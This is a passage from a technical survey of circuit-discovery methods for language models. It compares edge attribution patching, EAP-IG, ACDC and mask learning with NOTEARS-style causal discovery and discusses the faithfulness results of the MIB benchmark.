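where y_j is the output of component j in the current run and ỹ_j is its stored output from the corrupted prompt. A mask of 1 keeps the edge, 0 corrupts it, and 0.5 passes on an equal mixture.

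With n edges, the possible mask settings form an n-dimensional cube. Each corner sets every mask to zero or one and so defines a circuit. The all-ones corner is the full model on the clean prompt, and the all-zeros corner is the model on the corrupted prompt. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* calls the corners hard circuits and calls an assignment of real numbers to the edges a soft circuit.

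### One function behind three methods

This derivation combines these papers' definitions to relate exact patching, edge attribution patching (EAP) and mask learning. Let F(z) be the metric, such as the logit difference, when the network runs with masks z. Let **1** be the all-ones vector and u_e the vector with a 1 at edge e and zeros elsewhere.

On the cube, exact patching of edge e moves one mask from 1 to 0:

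exact effect of e = F(**1**) − F(**1** − u_e)

This is a finite difference, the change in F over a step of length 1.

For EAP, the chain rule gives the slope of F at the same corner. The mask z_e affects F only through the value that the edge carries, and that value changes at the rate (clean − corrupted) as z_e increases. So

∂F/∂z_e at **1** = (clean − corrupted) · (gradient of the metric with respect to the edge's value)

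*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) defines the EAP score with (corrupted − clean) in the first bracket. The score is therefore the partial derivative of F with its sign reversed, which doesn't affect the ranking because edges are ranked by absolute value. Conmy and colleagues use the same chain rule for whole components, with a factor that interpolates between the clean and corrupted outputs.

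The finite difference and the derivative are related by

F(**1**) − F(**1** − u_e) = average of ∂F/∂z_e as z_e goes from 0 to 1, with all other masks at 1

EAP uses the slope at one end of this line instead of the average slope along it. The two are equal if F is linear in z_e, but otherwise they can differ by any amount.

Mask learning also uses the derivatives, but recalculates them as the masks change. It moves z through the cube by gradient descent on a loss, usually the KL divergence plus a sparsity term, and then rounds the final z to a corner. ACDC moves only between corners, changing one mask at a time from 1 to 0 and measuring the finite difference from its current corner.

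The methods don't always use the same function on the cube. EAP can't use the KL divergence as its F because the divergence has its minimum of zero at the all-ones corner, so its gradient there is zero. Syed and colleagues used task metrics for this reason. The zero gradient is less of a problem for mask learning, since the sparsity term moves the masks away from the corner, and the divergence then has a nonzero gradient.

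This cube does not include denoising, which puts a clean activation into a corrupted run. At the all-zeros corner, every component receives corrupted inputs, so y_j equals ỹ_j for every component after the embedding. Changing one mask to 1 therefore has no effect unless the edge starts at the embedding. Denoising needs the stored clean value, which would give a second cube with the roles of the two prompts exchanged. The derivatives at the all-zeros corner are also zero for edges that don't start at the embedding, so a mask-learning method that started there would have almost no gradient to follow. Bhaskar and colleagues raise the target sparsity gradually from zero, so their search begins near the full model.

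### When the metric is not additive

If F were a linear function of the masks, the methods would agree. Each edge would have one fixed effect, EAP would measure it exactly, and the k edges with the largest effects would form the k-edge circuit with the highest metric. The methods disagree because the effect of one edge depends on which other edges are present.

The simplest case is an OR gate, in which either of two edges is enough to produce the output. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer toy transformer of this kind, using zeros as the corrupted values. In terms of masks, its output is

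F(z₁, z₂) = 1 − max(0, 1 − z₁ − z₂)

F equals 1 at three of the corners and 0 only when both masks are 0. At the all-ones corner, exact patching and the gradient both give each edge an effect of 0, so ranking edges by either one would discard both edges. ACDC removes the first edge it tests because F stays at 1. Removing the second edge would then lower F to 0, so ACDC keeps it. Which edge ACDC keeps depends only on the order of testing.

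For mask learning, suppose the loss is 1 − F plus a small penalty on z₁ + z₂. The loss is lowest along the line z₁ + z₂ = 1, which includes the point where both masks are 0.5. Rounding the masks at that point could keep both edges or neither. Mask-learning methods often draw masks from the hard-concrete distribution, which makes values of exactly 0 or 1 likely.

Conmy and colleagues' tests matched most of this. ACDC recovered one input to the gate, a gradient-based importance score recovered neither, and a mask-learning method recovered one input along with several unnecessary components.

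ACDC takes account of the edges it has already removed, which is why it keeps the OR gate's second input, but it can't reconsider those removals. Bhaskar and colleagues' objection that ACDC does not capture interactions between edges therefore seems too broad. EAP does miss this kind of interaction, because it measures every edge with all the others present.

### Comparison with NOTEARS

The table compares NOTEARS with circuit discovery by mask learning, the form of circuit search that resembles it most.

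| | NOTEARS | Mask learning for circuits |
|---|---|---|
| What is searched | A d × d matrix W of real weights between variables | One mask in [0, 1] for each edge of a known graph |
| Data | Independent observations of all d variables | Pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, with a network that researchers can rerun |
| Score | Squared error in predicting every variable from its parents | Divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's |
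| Constraint | No cycles, h(W) = 0 | A target sparsity |
| Penalty | λ times the sum of absolute weights | A term that pushes the masks towards the target sparsity |
| Final threshold | Weights below 0.3 in absolute value become 0 | Masks become 0 or 1 at a cutoff such as 0.5 |

The two methods are most alike in how they optimise. Both replace a discrete choice of edges with real numbers, follow a gradient and round at the end. They also enforce their constraints in similar ways. NOTEARS adds αh + (ρ/2)h² to its score and raises α while cycles remain. Bhaskar and colleagues add λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)², where s is the current sparsity and t is the target, and adjust both multipliers by gradient ascent during training.

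An entry of W estimates the strength of a causal effect, and its size depends on the units of the variables. A mask entry has no units and does not estimate strength, because the network's frozen weights determine what each edge does. DCDI is more similar to circuit discovery in this respect, because it learns a probability for each edge and separates the edge's presence from its strength.

EAP scores edges without an optimisation loop, so it needs a final step to turn the scores into a circuit. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes two ways to do this. The simpler one keeps the n highest-scoring edges, but these may not form a complete path from input to output. The other is a greedy search that starts at the logits and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge leading into a component already in the circuit. This guarantees that every component in the circuit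 has a route to the output, but some may receive nothing from the input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) uses this search and likens it to Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths.

Researchers also have to choose whether to rank edges by signed or absolute score. Signed scores favour edges that help the model perform the task, while absolute scores also let in edges that hurt performance. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* argues that these harmful edges belong in the circuit because they are part of what the model does. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) cautions that absolute scores can bring in too many negative edges and make the circuit less faithful. It replaces greedy selection with an integer linear program that finds the best subset of edges for a given budget while keeping the circuit connected. This improves the selection, but adding up fixed scores still treats the metric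 as linear in the masks. The program therefore can't correct errors in the scores or account for interactions such as the OR gate.

### What a known order changes

Because a transformer's layers fix the order of computation, any subset of the edges is acyclic, and every binary edge mask defines a valid circuit. Circuit discovery therefore needs no acyclicity constraint and never has to choose an edge's direction.

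The architecture fixes the order of the variables, which removes several of the problems with NOTEARS. There are no leftover cycles to delete and no equivalence class of graphs whose arrows point in different directions. Yin and colleagues point out that the criticism based on sorting variables by variance doesn't apply either, because the optimiser can't change the order.

However, knowing the order doesn't make a circuit easy to find. It removes the need to enforce acyclicity, the problem NOTEARS was designed to solve, but still leaves many possible subsets of edges to search. With a known order, the NOTEARS problem splits into separate regressions only because its score has one term for each variable. The circuit objective has a single term, measured at the output. Whether an edge in layer 2 matters can depend on whether the circuit keeps an edge in layer 9, so a researcher can't choose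 the edges for each component separately. The loss is also non-convex in the masks because the network is nonlinear.

### Free interventions on a deterministic system

Cheap, exact interventions solve some problems that observations can't. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) gives the classic example of a variable X₁ that affects X₃ directly and also through X₂, with the two effects cancelling. X₁ and X₃ then look independent, and a method that relies on independence tests removes the arrow between them. Patching only the direct edge leaves the indirect effect in place, so the cancellation breaks and the output changes. (Backup heads are harder to detect, because they compensate in response to the patch itself.)

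Unlimited interventions don't guarantee a unique answer, though. In causal discovery, experimenting on every variable can narrow the candidates to the one true graph, under assumptions such as those behind DCDI. In the OR gate, a researcher can test all four combinations of masks and still find two one-edge circuits that reproduce the output equally well. Both are solutions because the objective is only to find a small circuit with the right output, and there are no more masks to test.

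Determinism creates a different problem for methods that use observations. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives the example of a chain X → Y → Z in which Y is an exact function of X. Once X is known, Y adds no information about Z, so the PC algorithm removes the edge from Y to Z. It also removes any edge between X and Z, because they are independent given Y, and Z ends up with no causes. A transformer's activations are all exact functions of the prompt, so independence tests on them risk the same failure. Patching avoids this failure because it can change Y while X stays fixed, which never happens in the observational data.

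### A score for one behaviour

NOTEARS scores a graph by how well it predicts every variable in the system, so an edge is kept only if it helps explain the data as a whole. The circuit objective measures only the model's output on one set of prompts, so a component that strongly affects many others may still be left out if none of those effects reaches the output.

The choice of corrupted prompts restricts the circuit further. If component j has the same output on both prompts (y_j = ỹ_j), the masks on its outgoing edges have no effect on F, so the sparsity constraint will remove those edges however much the model relies on them. A causal graph is meant to describe the system itself, but the edges that belong in a circuit can change with the task, the metric or the contrast between prompts.

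### Is ACDC constraint-based or score-based?

Yin and colleagues compare circuit methods to constraint-based methods, and ACDC's repeated pruning to the PC algorithm in particular. On this reading, ACDC's τ acts like the significance level in an independence test.

ACDC's removal rule, however, has an exact score-based interpretation. Define the score of a subgraph H as

S(H) = D(full model ‖ H) + τ|H|

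Removing an edge lowers the penalty term in S by τ and changes the divergence. S therefore falls exactly when the divergence rises by less than τ, which is the condition ACDC uses to remove an edge. ACDC thus minimises a penalised score by greedy removal, with τ as the penalty per edge. The penalty in BIC works the same way.

This makes ACDC similar to the backward phase of greedy equivalence search (GES), with two main differences. GES first builds up a graph by adding edges, and it then makes the best available removal at each step, whereas ACDC accepts the first removal that passes. ACDC's result therefore depends on the order in which it tests edges. On one task, Conmy and colleagues got better results by going through the heads in each layer in the reverse of their usual order.

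The score-based description is more accurate, because ACDC evaluates the whole subgraph with a single number, while PC has no overall score. Yin and colleagues' comparison is still a useful reminder that testing edges one at a time can miss causes. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) notes that both PC and GES can miss an exclusive-or (XOR) relation, where an effect occurs when exactly one of two causes is present. If the causes are independent fair coin flips, neither one alone is correlated with the effect, so PC removes both arrows, and adding either one alone doesn't improve GES's score. Patching detects both, since flipping either cause always changes the result. With an OR gate, each cause is correlated with the effect across many coin flips, so PC keeps both arrows, but patching one cause while the other is present changes nothing.

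## Scoring every edge with one gradient, and where the score is wrong

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces ACDC's edge-by-edge tests with scores computed from a single gradient. This requires treating the metric as linear in the activation each edge carries, which is often a poor assumption. The scores still rank edges well enough to compete with ACDC, and it isn't obvious why.

### Attribution patching for components

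In 2023 Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating the effects of patches instead of running them. He worked in the denoising direction, putting clean activations into the corrupted run, so he took the gradient at the corrupted prompt:

estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · (gradient of the metric at the corrupted prompt)

The dot means multiplying the two vectors element by element and adding the results. The backward pass gives the gradient for every activation at once, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough for all the patches together.

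Attribution patching saves more compute as the number of patches grows. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, a 30,000-fold reduction.

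On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the estimates agreed well with exact patching for attention heads' outputs, queries, keys and values, and for most whole layers. They were poor for the first MLP layer and the residual stream. Nanda suspects that the first MLP layer works as an extension of the token embedding, where values halfway between two tokens mean little.

The linear estimate is inaccurate for the residual stream largely because the normalisation step rescales the stream to a fixed length. Lengthening a vector before this step doesn't change the result, so the gradient is zero along the vector's own direction. If a patch replaces the whole stream with a vector at right angles to it, the linear estimate includes the effect of adding the new content but not of removing the old. One head's output is a small part of the stream, so normalisation matters less when only that output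 is patched.

Nanda recommended using the method for exploration, then checking the highest-scoring components with exact patches. This procedure wastes one check on each false positive, but it misses false negatives because their scores are too low for them to be checked.

### One backward pass for every edge

Nanda also scored the connections between pairs of heads. Only a few had large scores, and some of these matched the circuit Wang and colleagues had found by hand. For example, one of the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name depended strongly on three heads that detect the repetition.

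Syed and colleagues made this into a full discovery algorithm, EAP. They patch in the noising direction, so they take the gradient at the clean prompt. The first-order Taylor expansion is

metric with edge e corrupted ≈ clean metric + (corrupted value − clean value) · (gradient at the clean value)

The last term is the edge's score, and the whole procedure is short:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store every component's output.
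2. Do the same on the corrupted prompt.
3. Run one backward pass from the clean metric and store the gradient at every component's input.
4. For each edge from i to j, take the dot product of the change in i's output and the gradient at j's input.
5. Average over prompt pairs, sort the edges by absolute score and keep the top k.

Step 4 uses the gradient at j's input instead of a separate gradient for each edge. This is exact because the input to j is a sum with one term per incoming edge, and changing any term changes the sum by the same amount. With separate query, key and value inputs, GPT-2 small has 157 outputs (from the embedding, the heads and the MLPs) and 445 inputs. EAP therefore needs 157 differences and 445 gradients, and the 32,491 edge scores are dot products between them.

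### Averages and signs

An edge can help on one prompt and hurt on another. If its score is +0.4 on half the pairs and −0.4 on the rest, the signed scores average to zero, while the absolute scores average to 0.4. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, take absolute values before averaging to avoid this cancellation, and they credit the choice to Syed and colleagues. But they define the true effect as the absolute value of the average, so even a perfect linear approximation would overstate the importance of an edge whose effect changes sign.

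The sign of an edge's score also indicates what the edge does. On the indirect-object task, Syed and colleagues found mostly negative scores for edges out of the name movers, because corrupting those edges lowers the logit difference. Edges out of the negative heads, which push towards the wrong name, had mostly positive scores. EAP has an advantage over ACDC on this task because it ranks edges by absolute value and so keeps both groups, while ACDC missed the negative heads when it used the same metric.

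### Why KL divergence gives every edge a score of zero

EAP can't use the KL divergence as its metric, as the previous section noted. To see why, let p be the full model's distribution over next tokens and q the distribution after some change to the network. The gradient of the divergence with respect to the logits is

q − p

At the clean point nothing has changed yet, so q equals p and the gradient is zero. The backward pass multiplies this zero by the other derivatives, so every edge gets a score of zero.

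The true effects can be well above zero. Suppose a model chooses between two names and gives the right one a probability of 0.9. If corrupting an edge lowers the logit difference by 1, the probability falls to about 0.77 and the divergence rises to 0.059. ACDC would measure that rise, but the gradient estimate would be zero.

Any other smooth measure of distance from the model's own output has the same flaw. The flaw occurs only at the clean point, so a method can use the divergence if it also takes gradients elsewhere, as EAP-IG does between the two prompts.

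The task metrics that Syed and colleagues used instead also have problems. *How to use and interpret activation patching* notes that patches have mostly linear and additive effects on logits, while probability is exponential in the logits and exaggerates changes near a threshold. The logit difference therefore suits a linear method better. The usual metric for Greater-Than is a difference in probabilities, so EAP has to approximate an extra nonlinearity on that task.

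### EAP against ACDC

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already found by hand: indirect objects, Greater-Than and Python docstrings. They varied k for EAP and the threshold for ACDC, and plotted the share of the circuit's edges each method recovered against the share of other edges it wrongly included. They ran ACDC once with the task metric and once with KL divergence.

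EAP had the largest area under the curve on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the largest on the third. Syed and colleagues report that EAP had a higher average area across the tasks. On the indirect-object task, only six edges outside the hand-found circuit had absolute scores above 0.25.

The highest-scoring edges were mostly near the output. Edges from the heads that detect the repeated name, or steer attention away from it, had scores centred on zero. Keeping only high-scoring edges would therefore recover the name mover heads but miss much of the circuit that provides their input.

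EAP is faster than ACDC, but by less than Syed and colleagues suggest. ACDC takes one pass per edge, so the number of passes grows with the square of the number of components, not exponentially as they describe.

### How close the scores are to exact patching

The docstring model is small enough to patch every edge exactly. Syed and colleagues plotted the exact effects against the EAP scores and found a weak relation, with an R² of 0.27. The fitted line had a slope of 0.531, so they concluded that attribution patching makes edges look about twice as important as they are.

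The slope doesn't support that conclusion. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of about 0.52, so the ratio must be about 1.02. The two sets of scores are almost equally spread out, so the slope is well below 1 mainly because the correlation is weak. Swapping the axes would give a slope of about 0.51, and the same reasoning would imply that attribution patching underestimates the effects by half.

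Edge attribution patching (EAP) gave some individual edges scores that were too high. For the worst outliers, Syed and colleagues moved the edge's value gradually from clean to corrupted and recorded the logit difference along the way. The curve started steeply and then flattened, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated the total change. In one case, corrupting the edge raised the logit difference slightly, but EAP predicted a much larger rise.

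All the outliers Syed and colleagues examined this way started at the embedding. They explain the curve by noting that the model never receives a mixture of two token embeddings in ordinary use. Nanda had expected the linear estimate to do badly at the embedding for much the same reason.

### Curvature, cancellation and interaction

EAP's errors have different causes, and exact patching cures only some of them. The edge masks from the previous section help to separate them. Let g_e be the slope of the metric F with respect to mask e, and H_ef its second derivative with respect to masks e and f, both at the all-ones corner where every edge is clean. Removing a set S of edges changes the metric by approximately

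F(**1**) − F(**1** − u_S) ≈ Σ g_e − ½ Σ H_ee − Σ H_ef

Here u_S has a 1 for each edge in S, and the last sum counts each pair of edges in S once. EAP supplies the first sum. The second sum describes the metric's curvature as one edge changes alone, and the third describes how the effect of one edge depends on another. Exactly patching each edge on its own accounts for the second sum but not the third.

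**Curvature.** With all edges but one held fixed, F might have the form F(z) = tanh(3z), which rises steeply from zero and is almost flat by z = 1. Removing the edge changes F from 0.995 to 0, so the exact effect is 0.995. The slope at z = 1 is 3(1 − 0.995²), or 0.030, so the EAP score is 33 times too small. An unimportant edge with F(z) = 0.05z would rank above it.

At the other end, z = 0, the slope is 3 and the estimate is three times too large. When the response levels off at the clean end, a gradient taken there misses the edge, while one taken at the corrupted end exaggerates its effect. Nanda considered exaggeration the safer mistake, for the reason given above.

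If one key changes and the others stay fixed, the attention weight follows a sigmoid curve. When the weight falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the slope at 0.99 predicts a drop of only 0.045 instead of the actual 0.49. Kramár and colleagues found many false negatives among the queries and keys of Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, often where patching changed the attention weights a lot.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured such errors in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest exact effects, the average error as a share of the range of exact effects was 7% for Gemma-2-2B on Greater-Than, 18% for GPT-2 on indirect objects, 44% for GPT-2 on Greater-Than and 69% for Pythia-410M on factual recall. The method can therefore be fairly accurate on one task and poor on another, even with the same model.

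Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the network downstream of the patch. For MLP neurons, the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They take this as evidence against corrections aimed at local nonlinearities. It is weaker evidence against Kramár and colleagues' account of attention, because the comparison concerned MLP neurons and the softmax is part of the network downstream of the queries and keys.

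A component often affects the output by several routes, and the gradient at its input adds their effects together. When these effects nearly cancel, a small error in one can cause a large relative error in the total. Suppose the direct route contributes +1.00 and the route through later layers contributes −0.90, for a true total of 0.10. If the linear approximation makes the second route 10% too strong, at −0.99, the estimate falls to 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

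Kramár and colleagues attributed a second group of false negatives to cancellation between routes. As evidence, they divided each component's direct effect by its total effect. A ratio well above 1 means that other routes cancel most of the direct effect. The three clearest cases had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0, against a median of 0.77 for components with any direct effect. The first two fit the explanation well. The third component had no direct effect to cancel, so if cancellation caused that error, it must have been between indirect routes.

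**Interaction.** In an AND gate, the output needs both edges, so F = z₁z₂. When both edges are present (z₁ = z₂ = 1), each has a slope of 1 and an exact effect of 1, so EAP scores each correctly. But the two scores add up to 2, while removing both edges changes F by only 1. For the OR gate in the previous section, the sum is too low, because the two scores add up to 0.

Zhang and Wang point out that these cross terms affect the behaviour of a whole circuit but not the ranking of components by their separate effects. Measuring them all is impractical because the 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small form about 500 million pairs.

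### Why a poor approximation can still rank edges well

EAP does well against ACDC despite an R² of 0.27, partly because a circuit depends only on which edges rank highest. EAP can get the sizes of the effects badly wrong and still select the right edges, as long as it ranks the large effects above the small ones.

Zhang and Wang found that attribution patching's error for the top five components was 52% of the range on factual recall in Gemma-2-2B. Yet it ranked the effects of all attention heads better there than in any other test they report, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.72. The lowest correlation was 0.35, for Pythia-410M.

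A circuit built from the top-ranked components can omit an important one even when the ranking is accurate overall. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 heads with the largest exact effects. The head it missed, which detects repeated names, ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

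ACDC also differs from exact patching of each edge, because each of its tests depends on the edges it has already removed. EAP can therefore beat ACDC even when its scores aren't close to the exact ones. *MIB* tests this more directly, because it includes circuits built by patching each edge separately and exactly. It evaluates each method on circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards. It measures faithfulness as the share of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers, with the fully corrupted model as zero.

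The benchmark reduces the resulting curve to two numbers. CPR is the area under the curve, so it is higher for circuits that perform the task strongly. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so it is lowest when the circuit behaves like the model. The CMD values below come from *MIB*, and the CPR values come from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark.

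| Model and task | CMD, exact patching | CMD, EAP | CPR, exact patching | CPR, EAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 0.02 | 0.03 | 2.30 | 1.20 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect objects | 0.49 | 0.15 | 1.21 | 0.26 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

(Lower is better for CMD, higher for CPR.)

Exact patching wins or ties on CPR, so accurate scores seem to help find the edges that improve performance. But on CMD it loses both Qwen comparisons by a wide margin. *MIB* suggests two reasons. The benchmark ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and the method still scores each edge separately, so it misses interactions. EAP misses interactions too, so the smaller sample is the more likely reason for the difference between the two methods.

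Compensation by backup heads may also help the gradient match Wang and colleagues' circuit better than exact patching does. Nanda observes that the backup heads' responses can roughly cancel over the full step from corrupted to clean while being far from linear in between. The gradient score for these heads is then high even though their exact effect is small. This is an error relative to exact patching, but it improves EAP's agreement with that circuit, which includes the backup heads.

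### Hand-found circuits as ground truth

The comparison with ACDC is only as reliable as the reference circuits it uses. Conmy and colleagues warned of errors in these circuits, and Syed and colleagues point out that no reference circuits exist for tasks nobody understands yet. A method is penalized for finding a real edge that the original researchers overlooked. Those researchers also used patching themselves, so the reference circuits probably omit edges whose effects are hard to see with patching.

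One alternative is to build a model with a known circuit. *MIB* includes a network trained to perform the indirect-object task through a circuit that its designers chose. EAP's area under the ROC curve, again the measure, was 0.73 on this network, against 0.44 for random scores, so its ranking has some merit even when the reference circuit wasn't found by hand.

Exact patching scored only 0.28 on the same network. A small sample doesn't easily explain this result, because random noise pulls the area towards 0.5, not below it. Something in the set-up must have systematically ranked edges in the circuit below edges outside it. Until someone explains why, the result is poor evidence that gradients are better than exact patches.

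### The same shortcut in NOTEARS

EAP resembles a continuous search that stops after its first step. NOTEARS also follows the gradient of a score with respect to every possible edge, but it must recalculate that gradient as the weights change.

When the graph has no edges, W is zero and the gradient of the squared error with respect to w_ij is minus the covariance of variables i and j. Picking the edges with the largest gradients would therefore link the variables with the largest covariances. In a chain X → Y → Z with weights of 1 and noise of variance 1, X has a covariance of 1 with both Y and Z. An edge from X to Z, which the chain doesn't contain, would score as high as the real edge from X to Y.

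Starting from the full graph doesn't help. If the causal order is known and W contains every permitted edge, with weights fitted by least squares, the loss is at its minimum and every gradient is zero. KL divergence fails in EAP for the same reason.

EAP avoids both problems because it starts from a trained network and uses a metric that isn't at its minimum there. The network's weights already separate direct from indirect influence. If Z doesn't use anything the edge from X to Z carries, that edge's gradient is zero, even if X strongly affects Z through Y. EAP therefore resembles NOTEARS only loosely. Both use the slope of a score with respect to an edge, but EAP can stop after one gradient only because training has already fitted the weights.

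### Turning scores into a circuit

Syed and colleagues keep the k edges with the highest absolute scores. They also ran ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept. On the docstring task, the combination recovered the circuit better than EAP alone because ACDC can discard false positives. This takes far fewer tests than a full ACDC search, but it can't restore edges that EAP has removed.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* keeps the real-valued edge scores and compares tasks by the rank correlation between them. It applies a cutoff only when a definite circuit is required, taking the top 200 of more than 79,000 edges in Gemma-2-2B.

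One team in the 2025 shared task kept the EAP-IG scores and changed only how it selected edges. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* reports that when the team recalculated the scores on ten resamples of the data, 9.1% of the edges with non-zero scores changed sign at least once for GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, and 6.5% did for Qwen-2.5 on multiple choice. The team's first change was to drop edges whose sign was uncertain.

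The second change was to reserve a share of the circuit for edges that help performance. With a budget of 100 edges and a share of 0.6, the first 60 places go to the edges with the highest helpful scores, and the other 40 go to the remaining edges with the largest absolute scores. This limits how many harmful edges ranking by absolute score can add. The third change was the integer linear program described in the previous section.

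The gains were small and uneven. On the public test data, the program combined with the reserved share lowered CMD for GPT-2's indirect-object task from 0.0308 to 0.0294, but raised it for Gemma-2-2B from 0.066 to 0.076. Dropping uncertain edges usually improved CPR but could make CMD much worse, raising it from 0.025 to 0.285 for Qwen's indirect-object task on the validation data. Edges with an uncertain sign seem to contribute to the model's behavior, even if they add little to its performance.

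A higher CPR can mean a less accurate picture of the model. Gemma-2-2B reached a CPR of 5.6 on the indirect-object task with ordinary greedy selection, so its circuits recovered on average more than five times the full model's logit difference. Such circuits contain the edges that favour the right answer and leave out those that work against it.

Arad and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that all the submissions did as well as the strongest baselines or better. With all three changes, the selection team had a CMD of 0.45 for Llama-3.1 8B on multiple choice, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. Another team, which scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges, had a CMD of 0.02 for GPT-2 on the indirect-object task but 0.57 for Qwen, not far from the 0.72 for random scores.

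A third team averaged the scores from EAP and two versions of EAP-IG. On the indirect-object task with GPT-2, averaging gave a CPR of 2.11, higher than any of the three methods alone, which suggests that their errors partly cancel. On the multiple-choice task with Qwen, averaging did worse than the best of the three.

In the selection team's early experiments, the integer program found sets of edges with much higher total scores than greedy selection did, but the circuits were hardly more faithful. The team attributes this to the scores not matching the edges' true importance. More accurate scores might not be enough, though, because the program still doesn't account for interactions between edges.

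## Correcting the linear approximation

EAP takes the gradient only at the clean prompt and assumes the slope stays constant up to the corrupted value. Researchers have relaxed this assumption in three main ways, by averaging gradients from several points, recomputing the worst nonlinear step exactly, or adding a second derivative. Most of these methods are meant to approximate the effect of an exact patch more closely. EAP-IG, the simplest, measures a slightly different quantity, and this affects which edges it finds.

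### Averaging gradients between the two prompts

EAP-IG stands for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues devised integrated gradients in 2017 to find which parts of an input drive a network's output. If small changes to an input don't affect the output, the gradient at that input is zero. But if a baseline input gives a different output, the gradient must be non-zero somewhere between the two inputs, so averaging it along the path between them captures the effect.

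*Have Faith in Faithfulness* applies this idea to edges:

1. Run the model on the clean and corrupted prompts and store every component's output.
2. Make m blended inputs. Blend k has the token embeddings corrupted + (k/m)(clean − corrupted).
3. Run the model forwards and backwards on each blend and store the gradient at every component's input.
4. Average the m gradients.
5. Score each edge from i to j with the dot product of the change in i's output and the average gradient at j's input.

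With m = 1 the only blend is the clean prompt, and the method is plain EAP.

In the tanh example from the previous section, an edge had an exact effect of 0.995 but a gradient score of only 0.030, because the response was almost flat at the clean end. Five gradients taken at the midpoints of five equal intervals average 0.995. EAP-IG's own rule does less well because it takes the gradient at the clean end of each interval (z = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1). The result is 0.70, which is 30% too low but more than 20 times the original score. (These figures assume that the value the edge carries moves in proportion to the blend.)

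*Have Faith in Faithfulness* tried between 2 and 50 steps on three tasks. Two steps gave unfaithful circuits on Greater-Than, but every larger number worked about equally well, and the paper uses five to leave a margin. Integrated gradients normally needs 20 to 300 steps. Fewer may be enough here because two matched prompts are much closer together than, say, a photograph and the black image often used as its baseline.

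An even cruder method averages two gradients, one at the clean prompt and one at the corrupted prompt. EAP-IG beat it on only one of six tasks. In the tanh example, this method gives 1.51, about 1.5 times the true effect, while two-step EAP-IG gives 0.29. Two-step EAP-IG doesn't take a gradient at the corrupted prompt, so including that endpoint may matter more than the number of points in between.

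### Faithfulness on six tasks

The main experiment compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching of each edge in GPT-2 small. For every method, a greedy search built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, or up to 2,000 if no smaller circuit was faithful. Faithfulness is on the same scale as in *MIB*, where the fully corrupted model scores 0 and the full model scores 1.

| Task | Typical prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
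| Indirect objects | "…John gave a bottle of milk to" | EAP and EAP-IG level off near 0.6; exact patching with the logit difference soon passes 0.8 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" | Both trail exact patching up to about 500 edges, but exceed 0.8 |
| Greater-Than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" | EAP-IG is about 0.1 ahead of EAP in small circuits |
| Capital to country | "Tirana, the capital of" | EAP-IG is at least 0.2 ahead of EAP at every size |
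| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | EAP's circuits fail completely below 1,000 edges; EAP-IG's do not |
| Category names | "diamonds, and other" | At 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL divergence is fully faithful and EAP is about halfway there |

EAP-IG with the task metric matched or beat EAP throughout. The difference was largest on subject–verb agreement because EAP chose many heads that had no incoming edges in the circuit. The researchers prune such heads, which receive only corrupted input, and pruning left EAP's 100-edge and 200-edge circuits empty. EAP had also given a low score to the edge from the embedding to the first MLP layer, which every other method ranked highly and which the circuit needs. Nanda had already found attribution patching unreliable at that layer.

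On category names, EAP-IG with KL divergence did better than exact patching, but *Have Faith in Faithfulness* warns that it may have done so by leaving out heads that hurt the model's performance.

### Faithful circuits from inaccurate scores

EAP-IG's scores are hardly any closer to the exact effects than EAP's, although greater accuracy is the expected reason for it to find better circuits. Its average error was usually slightly smaller than EAP's, but the difference was tiny compared with the errors themselves. Its ranking of all the edges agreed less well with the exact ranking than EAP's did.

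EAP-IG did better than EAP on two other measures. Its scores had a Pearson correlation above 0.8 with the exact effects on every task, and the correlation was always higher than EAP's. A few very large values can dominate a Pearson correlation, so it mostly reflects the strongest edges. EAP-IG's top edges also overlapped more with the exact top edges, but only among roughly the first 50. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* concludes that EAP-IG gets the critical edges right and is no more accurate than EAP on the rest.

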